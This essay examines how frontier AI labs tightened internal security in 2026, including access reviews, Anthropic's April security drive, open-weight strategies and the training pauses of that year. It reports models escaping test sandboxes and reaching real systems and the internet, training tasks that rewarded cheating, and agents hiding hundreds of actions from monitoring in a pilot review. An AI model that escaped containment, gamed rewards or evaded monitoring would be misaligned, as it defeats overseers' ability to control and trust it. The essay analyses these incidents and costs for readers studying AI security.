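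Splitting the monorepo also doesn't remove earlier copies. Old versions may remain on laptops, in chat messages and in the monorepo's own history. A lab should assume that anyone who could read a method last year may still have it.

Reviewing access interrupts more people, though usually briefly. In a company of 3,000 where everyone changes teams once a year, about 12 people move each working day, and each may keep permissions from their old job. If a review removes 20 old permissions from each employee and 1% are still needed, it will cause 600 interruptions. The lab can limit the disruption by restoring access within minutes and recording the reason. A company that lets engineers join another team overnight, as OpenAI did with Codex, needs these reviews more than most but will also find them more annoying.

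Fixing the tools interferes most directly with experiments. OpenAI's researchers often modified their sandboxes, the isolated computing environments meant to contain models during testing, and Reuters's sources said that these changes were not always checked for security problems. Brockman told Stratechery that some of OpenAI's best engineers had designed a much more secure sandbox early in 2026. But models escaped from a sandbox in July, so either the new design was weaker than its builders thought or some tests were still running in older sandboxes.

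After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the affected jobs one at a time, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes. Some jobs restarted fairly quickly under new controls, and others needed changes first. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to new environments before other research, which is good evidence that tightening security needn't hurt safety research most.

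The first three steps mainly restrict people, while the last restricts programs. The companies' descriptions of their work in 2026 are mostly about programs, with much less about whether researchers can still ask a colleague for help.

### Anthropic starts in April

Anthropic began restricting which employees knew its secrets when it was much smaller. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that the company limited how many people knew each of its methods for getting more out of its computing power. Quite a few people could leak one method, but very few could leak them all. Setting these limits early is easier than taking access away from thousands of people later. Amodei gave no figures on how the limits affected research.

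In early April 2026, Anthropic put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

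If the 150 engineers spent two to three months on this, Anthropic used about 25 to 38 years of engineering time, not counting the researchers. The company cut the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems holding weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

The exit criteria are sensible, because a company that sends people back on a fixed date may leave the hardest problems unsolved. But the criteria help only with the areas they cover. Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, and in July it reported that its models had reached real computer systems from a badly configured outside test. Cathedral's intrusion in October suggests that employees' chat channels were another weak point.

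Anthropic started about four months before OpenAI's large reassignment, and before either company had disclosed the summer's incidents. This weakens Brockman's argument that OpenAI would have gained much less by starting earlier. Anthropic already had Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, but canceling unused accounts doesn't require such a model.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says that many of its safety and security goals will need large efforts across the whole company. The April drive shows one reason. A security team can write a rule about outgoing traffic by itself, but it needs the engineers who own each service to find out what the rule breaks.

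### Companies that release some of their weights

Google DeepMind's best-documented changes are to how it publishes research, such as the reported six-month embargo on some papers. Google keeps the weights of its main Gemini models private but releases those of a smaller family, Gemma. Google was already a large company with its own security staff many years before the AI race began, so it had less basic engineering to catch up on than OpenAI. Its monitoring was still slow to catch Ding.

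Meta has changed direction more than the others. It became the best-known American developer of open models by releasing the weights of its Llama series. In April 2026 it introduced its new flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model. In August it released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, according to the Hindustan Times. At the same time, Mark Zuckerberg urged the government to lower barriers to open models. Meta is therefore deciding for each model whether to release the weights, and it can use an open model to attract developers while keeping its best methods secret.

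Once a company releases a model's weights, it has no reason to hide the architecture from its own employees, because anyone who downloads the model can see it. The company still has reason to restrict internal access to work it hasn't released, such as the training data, the training recipe and its next model.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released the weights of Grok 2.5 in 2025, after newer models had replaced it. This resembles a secret with an expiry date. Researchers eventually get a model to study, while competitors get one that is no longer the company's best. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether the current model is safe.

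DeepSeek releases weights and publishes papers about its methods, yet its staff may have less personal freedom than researchers at the closed American labs. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that DeepSeek employees have had to hand over their passports and can't travel freely outside China. If the report is right, DeepSeek or the Chinese government is worried about what employees know beyond the published papers, or about losing them to competitors.

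Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, said it would release no product before it had built a safe superintelligence. Without customers, it doesn't have to worry about distillation or keep its models connected to the internet, but outsiders also have no product to test. A company with nothing to sell could also stay below the revenue threshold for SB 53's heaviest duties, even if its models became very capable.

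In the table, C marks a company's own statement or release, and P marks a press report. A dash means the comparison has no entry, though the company may have described its practice elsewhere.

| Company | Who inside sees designs | What it publishes | Are weights released? | What outsiders may examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff admitted to a project (P), with much of the most sensitive work in separate stores (C) | Reports on risks and incidents, few training methods (C) | Only for smaller models (C) | Material agreed with four outside assessors (C) |
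| Anthropic | In 2023, very few people knew all the main methods (C) | Risk reports and safety research, few training methods (C) | No (C) | For METR, roughly what its risk teams see, except architecture (C) |
| Google DeepMind | — | Papers, some after a six-month delay (P) | For Gemma, not Gemini (C) | Gemma's weights, and whatever it agrees with the outside auditors it has pledged to use (C) |
| Meta | — | Papers, after an extra review (P) | For Llama and Muse Glimmer, not Muse Spark (P) | Released weights, and whatever it agrees with the auditors it has pledged to use (C) |
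| xAI | — | — | For some older Grok models (C) | Released weights, and whatever it agrees with the auditors it has pledged to use (C) |
| Safe Superintelligence | — | No product planned before a safe superintelligence (C) | — | — |
| DeepSeek | — | Papers on its methods (C) | Yes (C) | The weights, but not the training data (C) |

The second column matters most for research culture, but it has the most gaps. Companies have good reasons to tell the public whether they release weights, but fewer reasons to explain which employees may talk to one another. For example, outsiders know more about what METR is allowed to see at Anthropic than about what an ordinary Anthropic researcher is allowed to see.

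### The training pauses of 2026

Nobody appears to have published figures comparing a lab's research output before and after it tightened security. The closest evidence is OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements about the work they stopped in 2026. Much of that work was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for doing them well.

| When in 2026 | Company | What stopped | Main reason |
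|---|---|---|---|
| April, for about a month | Anthropic | Changes to the tasks used in reinforcement learning | Some tasks rewarded cheating or were faulty |
| From April, in most teams until early summer | Anthropic | Most new product features | Security, reliability and privacy |
| After the July attack, for two weeks | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Models had escaped a test, and a new one might be very dangerous at hacking |
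| Summer, for several weeks | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Models had reached real systems during tests |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A model had gained limited internet access |

OpenAI's first pause lasted longer for some projects. OpenAI later said it had restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on August 28 but was still holding back some smaller experiments. Forkast reported that Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, said in August, "We are very far from everything running back to normal." *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that other research and product work continued.

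The second pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its research systems. The agents found unknown flaws and reached the live internet, so the pause gave the company time to fix real weaknesses. But its own tests may not have been enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this.

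The two OpenAI pauses lasted a total of 25 days, or about 7% of a year. That figure is a poor estimate of the research OpenAI lost, because teams that carried on with smaller experiments lost less and those waiting on the largest run lost more.

OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is the clearest statement from any lab that tighter security slowed it down. The company had some reason to emphasise the delay, since it was presenting the pause as evidence of its caution. Brockman similarly told Stratechery, while promoting Astra, that safety and security were "becoming almost the bottleneck to development". Neither he nor the company gave a figure for lost research.

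OpenAI estimates that ongoing monitoring of its models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored. If that use normally accounts for half of a lab's computing, monitoring adds 10% to the total. A lab with no spare chips would then get about 9% less work done (1 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 0.91). This is close to the 10% slowdown that Aschenbrenner assumed, but the monitoring is meant to stop models from misbehaving and does little to stop spies from stealing research methods.

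The pauses have the same limitation as evidence. Companies stopped training mainly because their models had broken out of tests or learned to cheat. A lab that published all its methods would still have had to stop, and one with strict compartments might have had to as well. Some measures, such as blocking outgoing traffic, hinder both an escaping model and a thief, but it would be wrong to attribute all 25 days to secrecy.

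### Why a slowdown would be hard to see

Neither company fell visibly behind. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, six days after restarting its largest run. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman called the model a "generational leap". But the release is weak evidence of the pause's effect, because OpenAI had done much of the work on Astra before the pause. Any delay would be more likely to appear in later models, including the future versions of Astra whose training OpenAI held back.

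METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, over a period that included the April security drive. This is good evidence that the drive didn't slow research drastically, but it can't rule out a smaller loss, because AI was speeding up the research at the same time. If AI tools had doubled Anthropic's pace and security had then cut its output by a tenth, METR would still have measured 1.8 times the earlier pace.

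OpenAI has the same problem. In September it described how AI was accelerating its own work, even as its chief scientist said he hoped the industry would slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A company in that position could tighten security and speed up in the same year, and managers might conclude that security had not slowed the work, even if it had.

A lab could separate the two effects by randomizing the order in which it moves projects to new systems. OpenAI moved its workloads one at a time, which comes close to an experiment, but it chose to move safety work first. If it had ordered the remaining projects at random, it could have compared those that moved in August with those still waiting. Suppose teams that had moved completed 45 experiments a week each, and teams still waiting completed 50. Since both groups would have the same AI tools,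 the 10% gap would be a fair estimate of how much the move slowed research at first. The lab would have to repeat the count a few months later to see whether people had got used to the new system.

The evidence so far suggests that a fast-growing lab can move hundreds of people to security, stop some training for weeks and remain a leading developer. It helped that OpenAI and Anthropic both did this within a few months of each other, because a company that stops alone may lose ground to its rivals. Aschenbrenner wanted a rule for every lab for that reason. The two labs' pauses overlapped partly by accident, after similar failures in the same summer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that labs and countries should start building tools to coordinate such pauses.

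The tent around o1 is the only detailed example of a frontier lab restricting what its own researchers can share with each other. The public evidence about its effect on research is one anonymous complaint and an unsourced claim that it slowed collaboration. OpenAI could learn more from its own records by counting how many people asked to join each tent, how long they waited, and how often a team inside one repeated an experiment that colleagues outside had already done.
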